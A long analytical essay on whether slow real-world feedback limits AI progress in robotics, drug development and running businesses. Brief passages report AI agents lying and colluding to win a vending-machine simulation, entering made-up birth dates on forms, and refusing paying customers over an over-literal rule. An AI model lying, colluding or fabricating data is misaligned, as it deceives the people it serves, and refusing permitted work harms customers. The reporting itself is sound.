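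One remedy is domain randomisation, which Figure used for its balance controller. Developers vary the physics between simulated environments, so the robot learns behaviour that works across the whole range. A robot handling the glass might learn to squeeze with 8 newtons every time, which is safe for glass but would crush a paper cup. Randomisation therefore works less well where a robot has to be both firm and gentle.

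Touch sensors help the robot respond to the real object. The fingertips of Figure's current robot detect forces as small as three grams' weight, so in principle it could start gently and tighten its grip when something slips. Developers can also replace hand-written physics with a learned world model, like the ones that generate traffic for self-driving cars. AgiBot's model predicts images of what should happen next, then computes the movement that would produce that result. It learns the effects of friction from recordings, but it needs recordings of the relevant objects, and hardly any showed zips.

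### A lasting limit or a bill to pay

Goldberg thinks that general-purpose robots will come eventually, but that companies can't collect data from robots that don't yet exist. He recommends that companies start with narrow jobs such as sorting parcels, use conventional engineering to make the robots reliable, and expand to other jobs as they collect data. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which takes this approach, so he has a stake in the advice. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) gives another reason to expect a long wait. It argues that coping with new places and moving precisely are largely separate abilities, so a robot that can cope with any kitchen may still be unable to thread a needle.

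There is growing evidence that the data is easier to get than it looked in 2025. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that learned from about 38,100 hours of open robot datasets and human video, with no privately collected data, and suggests that the data barrier "may be lower than commonly assumed". Researchers at the University of Maryland reached 92.5% success on four tasks with only 30 minutes of human video for each, UMIACS reports. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms even though all its folding demonstrations came from much smaller arms, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). Once a model has learned a skill, its owner can copy the model to every robot of the same design, so a larger fleet doesn't need more training.

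For common chores, the evidence suggests that companies can overcome the data shortage by spending more. They have found ways to collect data without robots, many people can collect it at the same time, and performance keeps rising as the data grows. Precise and unusual tasks could remain difficult for much longer, because few people film them and each one may need its own recordings. Customers still have to supply some of the data. Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to other companies' robots in October, and *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which those companies upload recordings of their own tasks for further training.

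Deployed fleets could supply those recordings at little extra cost, but only if the robots are useful enough for customers to keep. Customers kept Ambi's machines, which do a single job and have people on hand for the few parcels they drop each hour. They probably would not keep a household robot that fails at 44% of its chores, so for now Figure has to pay people to film themselves.

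## Laboratory science and new medicines

A company that lacks robot data can get it sooner by paying more people to record it at the same time. Medicine also involves waiting for living things to respond, as Kelly stressed, and spending more money can't shorten that wait in the same way.

### From idea to approval

Suppose a researcher suspects that blocking a particular protein would slow a disease. She starts with cells in a dish, and even this is slow. McCarty explains in *Levers for Biological Progress* that copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into living cells, which nearly every molecular biology experiment requires, takes up to a week, and that human cells then need about a day to divide. Chemists look for a molecule that blocks the protein and try the best candidates in animals, where one study can take months.

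If a molecule still looks promising, the company tests it in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarises the three phases as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes them. Phase I checks safety and finds a dose in 20 to 100 people, and about 70% of drugs move on. Phase II tests the drug in up to several hundred patients for signs that it works, and about a third of drugs move on. Phase III compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients.

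The first two durations in the table are older averages from *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*. The others cover 2011 to 2020 and come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

| Stage | Average time | Main reasons for the wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | 4.5 years | Repeated rounds of cell and chemistry experiments |
| Animal and other preclinical tests | 1 year | Dosing animals and watching for harm |
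| Phase I | 2.3 years | Recruitment, and raising doses in steps |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | Recruitment, treatment and follow-up |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | Recruitment at many hospitals, and longer follow-up |
| Review by the regulator | 1.3 years | Regulation |

The FDA says a phase I trial takes several months, so much of the 2.3 years probably goes to further trials, recruitment and waiting for decisions. IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, has measured some of these delays. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), written by an IQVIA executive, reports that clinical development took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before, and that enrolling patients took 16.3 months. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) put the gaps between trials at 17 months over a whole programme. The next edition, IQVIA Institute's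 *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), found that these gaps had grown by three months.

If a drug goes through three trials in a row and each takes 16.3 months to fill, recruitment and the gaps between trials account for more than half of the ten years of clinical development. Eliminating both would make development a little over twice as fast. AI could help by finding suitable patients and preparing the next trial early. Bijan Salehizadeh, a biotech investor quoted in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), expects AI to help mostly with statistics and paperwork, and not with the harder job of enrolling patients at hundreds of sites.

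How long it takes to learn whether a drug works depends on the disease and on what regulators accept as proof. Doctors often know within days whether an antibiotic is working, but they need years to tell whether a drug prevents fractures. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* reports a median of 7.2 years of clinical development for rare-disease drugs, but 2.9 years for adagrasib, a lung cancer drug. The FDA approved adagrasib provisionally because it shrank tumours, which doctors can see on a scan within weeks, instead of waiting to see how long patients lived.

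### Fifty years of biology in five

Amodei predicts that powerful AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs people or laboratory robots, and invents new methods. A system that only analysed existing data would do much less.

He bases the forecast mainly on the claim that a few discoveries drive most progress. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or changing living things, and that these account for more than half of all progress. One example is CRISPR, which lets scientists edit genes. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could also have been made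 sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for editing.

He also argues that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AIs could pursue many in parallel. He suspects that hundreds are within reach.

CRISPR's history supports him only in part. Some of those 25 years were spent on work that had to come first. Biologists needed databases of virus genomes before they could notice, in 2005, that CRISPR sequences matched viruses, and they needed an experiment in 2007 to show that the sequences protect bacteria. Scientists turned CRISPR into a programmable editing tool in 2012, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it about eleven years later, in late 2023. If AI made ten discoveries of that importance in its first year, treatments based on them would, at the same pace,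 arrive after Amodei's ten years. His forecast is therefore much more plausible for biological knowledge than for medicines, unless trials also get faster.

Other critics think he is too cautious. They object that he considers millions of AIs somewhat cleverer than the best people, but not what happens if AI later becomes far cleverer and more numerous. These AIs could give more thought to the problem of slow experiments than civilisation has given to any subject, and the critics don't see how anyone can be confident that they would find no way round it. The critics also expect humanlike robots to speed up experiments at least tenfold. That seems possible in the laboratory, where many delays come from people's working hours and mistakes, but much less so in trials that follow patients for years.

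### Robots at the bench

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which operates automated laboratories, reported an experiment run largely by GPT-5. The model designed chemical mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots prepared the mixtures and measured how much protein each one made, and the model used the results to plan the next round. In six rounds they tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%, from $698 a gram with the previous best method to $422. People still prepared the chemicals, loaded the machines and improved the procedures.

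A scientist preparing a hundred mixtures a day would have needed 360 working days to test all 36,000. The robots avoided this delay by testing about 6,000 mixtures in each round, although the rounds still had to run one after another. Working without living cells also removed the wait for cells to grow. The companies showed that they could make only one protein more cheaply, and cheaper protein is useful for research but is not a new medicine.

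Automation can also produce wrong answers quickly. In 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Nature* that in 17 days its A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted. Robots mixed and heated powders and scanned them with X-rays, and software analysed the scans to determine whether each attempt had worked. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the scans and concluded in 2024 that the laboratory had made no new materials. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than in the structures the software looked for. The Berkeley team defended its demonstration of automation but accepted that a human expert could analyse the scans better. The A-Lab's loop time was short, but it couldn't learn much from results it misread.

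Laboratory work also runs into problems that nobody thought to measure. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose group took six months to discover that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. To catch such a fault, a robot would have to detect an oily film that wasn't supposed to be there. Handling animals is even harder for robots. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, says in Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* that industrial robots still struggle with biology research and that no machine comes close to the human hand.

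Some of the biological delay can shrink too. Molecular biologists often copy DNA inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes at best. McCarty points to a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes. He suggests that faster cells, or methods that need no cells, could save a day or two per experiment. He also wants cheaper DNA, whose price fell 200-fold in twenty-five years but stopped falling around 2020.

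### Good molecules for the wrong targets

Faster laboratory work produces more medicines only if the results predict what will happen in patients, and often they don't. About 90% of the drugs that enter clinical trials fail, according to Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*.

Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, blames the gap between what laboratories can measure and what helps patients. He also co-wrote a review led by Andreas Bender, *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), which calls AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". The review modelled improvements at different stages of drug development and found that raising the success rate around phase II would help most. Much AI work instead goes into finding molecules that bind to a given protein, because data on binding are plentiful. Databases already list more than a million such biologically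 active molecules, but companies sell only a few thousand drugs. A drug also has to reach the right tissue, spare other tissues and act on something that drives the disease.

Daphne Koller, founder of the AI drug company insitro, thinks the last of these is the hardest. Shaywitz reports her saying that the industry is getting good at making keys (drugs), but often "for the wrong locks" (the proteins they act on). About a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved 37 targets. If companies don't know which proteins to target, better design software will help them produce unsuccessful drugs sooner.

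People often cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a reason to expect more from AI. It learned from decades of carefully recorded protein structures, and biologists already had ways to check its predictions. Transformer notes that no comparable record exists for cancer, and that researchers can't follow a tumour cell as it evolves because measuring its contents kills it. The missing data would have to come largely from patients, so better models need more trials, which take as long as they do today.

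A smarter AI could still learn more from each trial, and it may not have to understand the whole body. Koller thinks models of particular diseases would be enough. Shaywitz adds that human genetics, or a pattern that nobody can explain, might also predict which drugs will work. Poor data therefore cast more doubt on curing all disease within a decade than on making rapid progress on a few well-chosen diseases.

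### AI-designed medicines in late 2026

By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug from Takeda on which the agency should decide in early 2027. Its status as an AI drug is disputed because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with conventional simulation of molecules. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, ranks rentosertib first. Insilico Medicine developed that drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and used AI both to find the target and to design the molecule.

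In the phase IIa trial of rentosertib, doctors measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. IntuitionLabs reports that over 12 weeks this volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. That is encouraging for a disease that normally gets steadily worse. But the trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so each average comes from fewer than twenty people, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer. Insilico gave the first dose in its 320-person phase III trial in September 2026.

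Other candidates have done worse. Recursion's drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain proved safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little sign of working, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). The company later dropped it. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS failed in an early trial.

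The overall figures fit Koller's diagnosis. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase I, which mainly tests safety, but only about 40% passed phase II, a rate similar to that of other drugs. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, gives a phase I pass rate of 75% for small companies using AI, well above the rate for similar companies not using it, and again finds no difference in phase II. Both samples are small. If AI raised the phase I pass rate from 70% to 85% but didn't change the pass rates for later phases, about a fifth more drugs would reach the market, and each would take as long to get there as before.

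There is little evidence that AI has saved time after the design stage. Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a molecule ready for preclinical testing, compared with the usual 4.5 years for discovery, although the two figures may not cover quite the same work. The resulting drug, rentosertib, took about four years and seven months from the start of phase I to the start of phase III. The average is nearly six years, but one drug is not enough to show that AI made the difference. Nearly two of those years passed between the first phase IIa results and the first phase III dose, while treatment in the phase IIa trial lasted 12 weeks. Across the industry, Roland finds no effect of AI on overall speed so far.

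Primack and Rychlewski report that AI's advocates oppose a slowdown because it would delay life-saving medicines. A drug discovered a year later will normally reach patients a year later, however long its trials take, so the length of trials doesn't refute this argument. But the loss is large only if AI would have found drugs that work, and the phase II results don't yet suggest that it finds them more often than people do, though more capable models may change that. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley with a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer, has written that she would "wait a little longer for a cure" if it meant approaching AI more carefully.

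### Could a trial take one year?

Amodei has suggested that trials might take a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. If half of all drugs succeeded instead of a tenth, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines, but the patients in each trial would still need time to respond to the drug.

A better drug can shorten a trial in one way, because a large effect is easier to see. Suppose a fraction *p₁* of patients get worse within a year without the drug and a fraction *p₂* with it. By the usual statistical standards, each of the two groups needs about

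n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. If the drug cuts the share who get worse from 20% to 16%, n is about 1,440. If it cuts the share to 2%, n is only 44. A company can find 88 patients much sooner than 2,880, so Amodei is right that excellent drugs would need less recruitment. The year of follow-up stays the same.

Small trials also provide less evidence about safety. RAND's statistical reasoning about self-driving cars applies here too. If none of 44 treated patients has a serious reaction, doctors can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 7%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 patients with no serious reactions.

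Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Results in rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs unusually well, and 84% of phase III trials for the disease succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare, so a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. A drug that prevented nearly all fractures would need fewer participants, but existing treatments already prevent some of them, which limits how much a new drug can improve on those treatments.

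Doctors could instead measure bone density, which changes before anyone breaks a hip. Such a substitute is called a surrogate endpoint. Researchers spent 12 years trying to get regulators to accept this one, and Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque process more than the science. Once regulators accept a surrogate, trials of every later drug for the disease can use it, so one long effort can shorten many trials. AI could help find new surrogates, but researchers would still have to check them against eventual patient outcomes. Computer models might also replace some trials, and the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) calls on regulators to test these models against real patient outcomes, not merely against other models.

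Regulators could remove some delays now. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo that patients there get their first dose in about half the time it takes in the United States. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei also asks for reform, so that regulators are ready for treatments that work unexpectedly well. Both want better endpoints, but Teslo puts more weight on running many more early human trials, because they supply the data that AI lacks.

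### A vaccine in eleven months

The Covid-19 vaccines show how much of the usual schedule can go when governments and companies treat the delay as an emergency. Before 2020, the fastest vaccine had taken about four years. Moderna's took 340 days from the final design to emergency authorisation in the United States:

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final design to first volunteer | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
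| First volunteer to start of phase III | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Start of phase III to final efficacy result | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
| Efficacy result to emergency authorisation | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

Designing the vaccine took about two days once Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, so even an AI that designed it instantly would have saved only those two days.

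Most of the time saved came from overlapping steps that are normally done one after another, and from paying for speed. Moderna started phase II before phase I had finished, and recruited 30,000 people in three months. The American government paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and the FDA examined data as they came in. None of this required better science, which suggests that money and organisation could also remove years from other programmes. Doing this for every drug would be expensive, because most candidates fail and companies would often build factories they never used.

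Moderna's trial still involved some waiting. Volunteers needed two doses 28 days apart, and the trial counted cases only from two weeks after the second. The FDA wanted at least two months of safety data after the last dose for half the participants. Moderna also had to wait for people to catch the virus. The trial produced its result after 196 cases, 185 of them in the placebo group, and these accumulated quickly because Covid was spreading fast. If cases had been ten times rarer, the trial would have needed about ten times as many people or ten times as long.

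The eleven months also don't include years of earlier research. Scientists studying the related MERS virus had already worked out how to hold the spike protein in the right shape, and others had spent decades on mRNA. Treatments for a disease without that groundwork, such as Alzheimer's, would take longer to develop. Alzheimer's patients also decline over years, so even a trial with unlimited money would need years to show whether a drug slowed the decline.

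Doctors began to notice heart inflammation in a small number of vaccinated people, mostly young men, only in spring 2021, when the vaccines were already in wide use. Moderna had vaccinated about 15,000 people in its phase III trial, enough to rule out side effects more common than about one in 5,000. The heart inflammation was rarer than that across the whole population, so it took millions of doses to find.

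## Office work and running a company

Office workers mostly read, write, talk and decide, and AI can do much of that within seconds. Finding out whether a decision was right is slower. A customer may answer an email within the hour, but a company may need a year to learn whether it hired the right manager and several years to learn whether it entered the right market. Tom Reed and Tom Davidson disagree about how much of this feedback an AI system would need before it could do such work well.

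### Reed's case for practice

Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that automating AI research would not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything else. In his view, a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers would not work out how to manage a large company while cut off from the economy.

Reed thinks AI models get good at whatever they have been able to practise, rather than acquiring a general intelligence that raises every skill at once. That would explain why a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practising law, and still lose at noughts and crosses. He also points to the way companies build environments for reinforcement learning, which are artificial tasks with automatic scoring. Mechanize, a company that makes them, says each one is a week's work by one engineer to fix one failure in a leading model. If models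 generalised well, AI companies would have less reason to pay for fixes to individual failures.

Reed writes that AI models have nothing suitable to practise on for most jobs. The internet is full of advice about negotiating, for example, but it has few records of what each side knew, offered and got. Programming is the main exception, because the code on the internet is the work itself. Reed compares training a language model for most other jobs to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

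He gives the same answer to people who rely on sample efficiency. A learner that needs a thousandth as many examples still can't learn without any. He asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed, and guesses that reaching its current ability would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most occupations today are in the position programming would have been in without the internet.

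Reed doubts that AI researchers could use simulation to supply the missing experience. They could build an imaginary company, but without real customers they couldn't tell whether an AI had learned to run companies or only to run that simulation. His second objection, which is more speculative and which he credits to the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, is that what people will pay for a new product is only settled when they see it and choose. No simulator could therefore contain that information beforehand, and even a very clever system couldn't deduce it.

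Reed's objection from economics is weaker than it sounds. It applies best to decisions that depend on what strangers will want, such as what to sell. Even there, companies forecast demand from surveys and past sales, and though often wrong, they do better than chance. A simulation with the wrong prices could still teach an AI to keep accounts or cope with a late delivery.

### When the test becomes the target

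Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Suppose researchers try 1,000 changes to a training method and keep the one with the highest test score. Suppose also that half the variation in scores comes from real skill and half from quirks of the test, such as its format. If the two are independent and follow bell curves, half of the winner's apparent gain will, on average, come from the quirks. If quirks cause nine-tenths of the variation, only a tenth of the gain will be real on average.

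Skill still improves in both cases, so Goodhart's law doesn't by itself make this kind of research useless. But it does mean that an isolated laboratory, with no customers to correct it, could greatly overestimate its progress.

Reed's evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI models fix bugs in real open-source software. He reports that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that the automatic grader accepts. A fix can pass a test and still be badly written or break something that the test doesn't cover. Programming has unusually good tests, so the gap between test results and acceptable work could be larger in sales or management. But if maintainers would accept the remaining fixes, the score is still meaningful, though too high.

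AI companies also deliberately target the tests. According to Interconnects' 2025 essay *State of play of AI progress*, they don't train on the test questions, but they pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that looks practically identical. A rapid rise on a benchmark therefore shows that a company can master a task it has chosen to work on, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks that nobody has chosen.

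### From chess to Go

Davidson answered this kind of objection in Forethought's September essay on data bottlenecks. He agrees that trained networks transfer poorly, since one that has mastered chess can't play Go, but argues that learning methods can transfer well. The method that trained AlphaZero to play chess also trained it to play Go. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, yet people use it to study string theory.

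Davidson therefore expects AIs in a data centre to invent a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does, rather than to learn every job there. Companies would then use this method on data from real workplaces. The AIs could develop it on programming and mathematics, then test how quickly they could use it to learn something very different, such as *World of Warcraft*, specialist accounting software or a government computer system. If it did badly, they would revise it and test it again. An AI company can check whether its method works for office tasks, which evolution couldn't do for human learning.

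Some of Davidson's examples support his argument better than others. Chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, and AlphaZero played millions of games to learn each. The transformer needed huge collections of images to learn image recognition. These methods transferred well, but only to subjects with plenty of data. His argument needs a method that learns from little data and transfers widely, and the only example on his list is the human brain. The brain proves that such a method is possible, but it doesn't show how hard one is to find.

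Reed doubts that isolated AIs could find it, because they would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one. Davidson replies that they would have some real tasks to check against. Reed partly concedes this in a footnote, noting that Anthropic can be its own customer for coding and for some marketing, communications and legal work. They still disagree about how varied the problems have to be, which nobody has measured.

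Davidson also admits it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training language models has improved so far. He is more hopeful about in-context learning, in which a model learns from material in its prompt without retraining. It already needs far fewer examples than training does, though he says it still has big weaknesses.

### Three hundred years in four months

Even an excellent learner would need some records of each job. Davidson suggests that 1,000 people in each occupation could record their screens and wear head cameras, giving an AI 300 years of experience to learn from within four months. The exact figure is 333 years, which is about eight full careers, or nearly 700,000 hours of recordings at 40 hours a week.

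But the recordings would cover 1,000 separate four-month periods. They could show a manager choosing between two candidates, but not how the new employee was doing a year later. Recording more people would add variety without making any of the periods longer. Companies could fill part of the gap with old emails, accounts and staff records, which show decisions together with their results but leave out the tacit knowledge behind them. For highly specialised roles, Davidson expects the AI to have to shadow the one person who does the job, as an apprentice would.

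Reed expects all this to take much longer. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, an AI company would first need months of recordings. Its first attempt to use them would fail, and learning to use a new kind of data would take more time. He thinks such delays could add several years. Both his estimate and Davidson's are judgements rather than measurements.

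Davidson is more worried that companies will refuse to share their data. A firm's records may set it apart from its competitors, and an AI trained on them could work for those competitors. AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Davidson thinks AI companies could offer a firm more for its records than it would earn from keeping them to itself, for example by paying in shares. They could also train a separate AI that works only for that firm, though it would learn more slowly than one trained on many firms' data.

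He grants that these deals might still fail. Executives may not trust the AI company or may hold out for a better price, employees may resist helping to replace themselves, and the law may restrict the use of customers' data. He expects competition to weaken this resistance, because once one firm in an industry has automated, the others will struggle to avoid doing the same. Where firms compete hard, he expects AI to have learned most of the work within a year after a software intelligence explosion. The forecast depends on that explosion happening, which he earlier gave a 10% to 40% chance. It is also of little use for predicting automation in hospitals, schools and government offices, which face less competition.

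### The trade in practice

AI companies are already paying for the experience their models lack. Transformer reports that their spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on computing. They also generate their own data, which by some guesses takes about a fifth of their compute. Firms that once hired crowds to label pictures now recruit credentialed experts to supply data, and OpenAI uses former bankers in the same way.

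Building a practice environment for each task is slow, but many can be built in parallel. Suppose a company wanted 100,000 environments and each took an engineer a week. That would be about 2,000 years of work, but 2,000 engineers could finish it in a year because few environments depend on each other. At $300,000 per engineer, it would cost $600 million, which the leading AI companies could afford.

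Expertise is harder to buy. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. He told Transformer that only a limited number of people are good enough at such attacks to design the tasks, and that a company that goes too fast will "just produce slop". Recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for today's training methods. Engineers can also fix only the failures someone has noticed, and many appear only when customers use the product.

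Companies would need to buy far less if practice on checkable tasks also improved work that no computer can check. A 2025 Interconnects essay questioned whether it would. It argued that reinforcement learning mostly helped models reason better about subjects already covered in their earlier training, and that using it to teach wholly unfamiliar subjects was a new area of research. The essay also predicted that AI would not cause seismic shifts in any field, but AI's results in mathematics in 2026 contradicted that prediction. Mathematics is the kind of checkable subject in which reinforcement learning should do best, however, so those results do not remove the doubt about work that computers cannot check, which even Davidson shares.

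Outsiders find it hard to test whether a model's programming skill carries over to office work, because AI companies don't disclose what they train their models on. If a new model is better at drafting contracts, the improvement may have come from training on programming, or the company may have hired lawyers to help train it on contracts.

### Shops, a café and fifteen websites

Running a small business requires many of the skills in dispute, and several groups have let AI try it. The longest-running experiment is *Project Vend*, in which Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in its first months, in 2025, partly because employees talked the AI into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that losing weeks became rare with newer models and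 better tools.

Anthropic had not trained the newer models to keep a shop, so some of their general improvement may have carried over to the task. But people also watched what went wrong and changed the set-up. One of the most useful changes was making the AI check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Anthropic also added a second AI as chief executive to impose discipline, but this AI approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, apparently because it ran on the same model and shared the shopkeeper's weaknesses. The shop still needed a great deal of human help beyond stacking the shelves. When reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* took over as customers of another AI-run vending machine, they talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

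Models have made much more money in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. By September 2026 the best model, GPT-6 Astra, finished with an average of $15,515, and the record had been rising by about $822 a month. A high balance doesn't always reflect good management. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) cites a July TechCrunch report that Claude Opus 5 succeeded in the simulation by lying and colluding. In a real business, lying can drive away customers and collusion can be illegal.

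Real customers have been harder to win. Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco. Slashdot quotes a reporter who visited on a sunny afternoon about five months later and found no other customers. By then, $60,000 was left. A clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, runs the company's café in Stockholm, while people make the coffee. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in its first month the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget, partly on setup. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that most days in November still brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many of those days the AI's computing cost at least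 as much as customers spent.

The most recent test used the strongest public models. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five online businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 for each business. All fifteen businesses lost money over 77 hours, for a total loss of $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
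| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. It even turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours too literally (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Its close relative GPT-6 Astra had multiplied its money thirtyfold in the simulation, where it ran a vending machine for a year. Running a new website for three days is a very different test, but Reed would have predicted the contrast.

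### Slow customers or poor learners?

Some of these failures have nothing to do with slow feedback. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes the "Hall of Shame" shelf where the baristas put Mona's stranger purchases. The staff corrected Mona quickly, but an Andon employee told the Associated Press that it forgot old orders once they no longer fitted into its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. As Davidson argues, a system with a better memory could have learned more from the same feedback.

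Other failures came from having too few customers to learn from. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, while a typical business run by people gets about 4%. Fable's eleven sales therefore came from about 650 visitors. At 4%, it would have made about 26 sales and, at the same average price, nearly covered its costs other than computing.

Suppose Fable had redesigned its web pages and wanted to know whether the new version sold more. The formula for the size of a drug trial works here too. To detect a rise from 1.7% to 4%, Fable would have to show each version to about 820 people, more than twice as many visitors in total as it had. To detect a rise to only 2%, it would need about 32,000 people for each version. Fable's total spending came to about $2.60 per visitor, so at that rate the second test would cost around $170,000.

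An established shop with a million visitors a month could run the same test in two days. As with Waymo's fleet, a larger business gets feedback faster, so firms that already have customers learn fastest. A smarter AI could start with a better guess about what people want, but it would have to pay for visitors like everyone else to test it.

These experiments did not compare AI with people doing the same work. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that he doesn't think people could do much better at running the vending machines. He has an interest in saying so, but plenty of new shops run by people lose money, and few websites make a profit in their first three days. The losses are therefore better evidence that AI cannot reliably make money on its own than that it does worse than an ordinary beginner.

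### What would change Narayanan's mind

In April 2025 Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discussed what evidence would count against his view that AI must learn many jobs in the real world. Ajeya Cotra, who then advised the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, worried that AI might learn mostly from simulations and from work inside AI companies. Narayanan named several things that would persuade him:

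- an AI that learned a real-world skill mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to a client;
- an agent that could shop or plan a wedding reliably, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell;
- a general personal assistant, within one or two years, that could send emails and book flights well enough that people would want to use it;
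- AI companies letting AI lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money.

Driving hasn't met the first test, because Waymo's cars learned on public roads and still had trouble with construction zones on freeways. The simulated vending machine hasn't met it either, because good results in the simulation haven't yet led to profits in real shops. METR's October assessment of Anthropic described AI that still relied on people for the most important parts of model training, so it was far from running the company.

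The tests for shopping agents and assistants are harder to score, because Narayanan made them depend on reliability and on whether people would want to use the product. The business agents offer some indirect evidence. Mona set up the café's electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating, which looks at least as hard as booking a flight. But Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Few people would let an assistant that did this fill in their passport details unsupervised, though a careful user could check each booking before paying. Narayanan's two-year period also doesn't end until April 2027.

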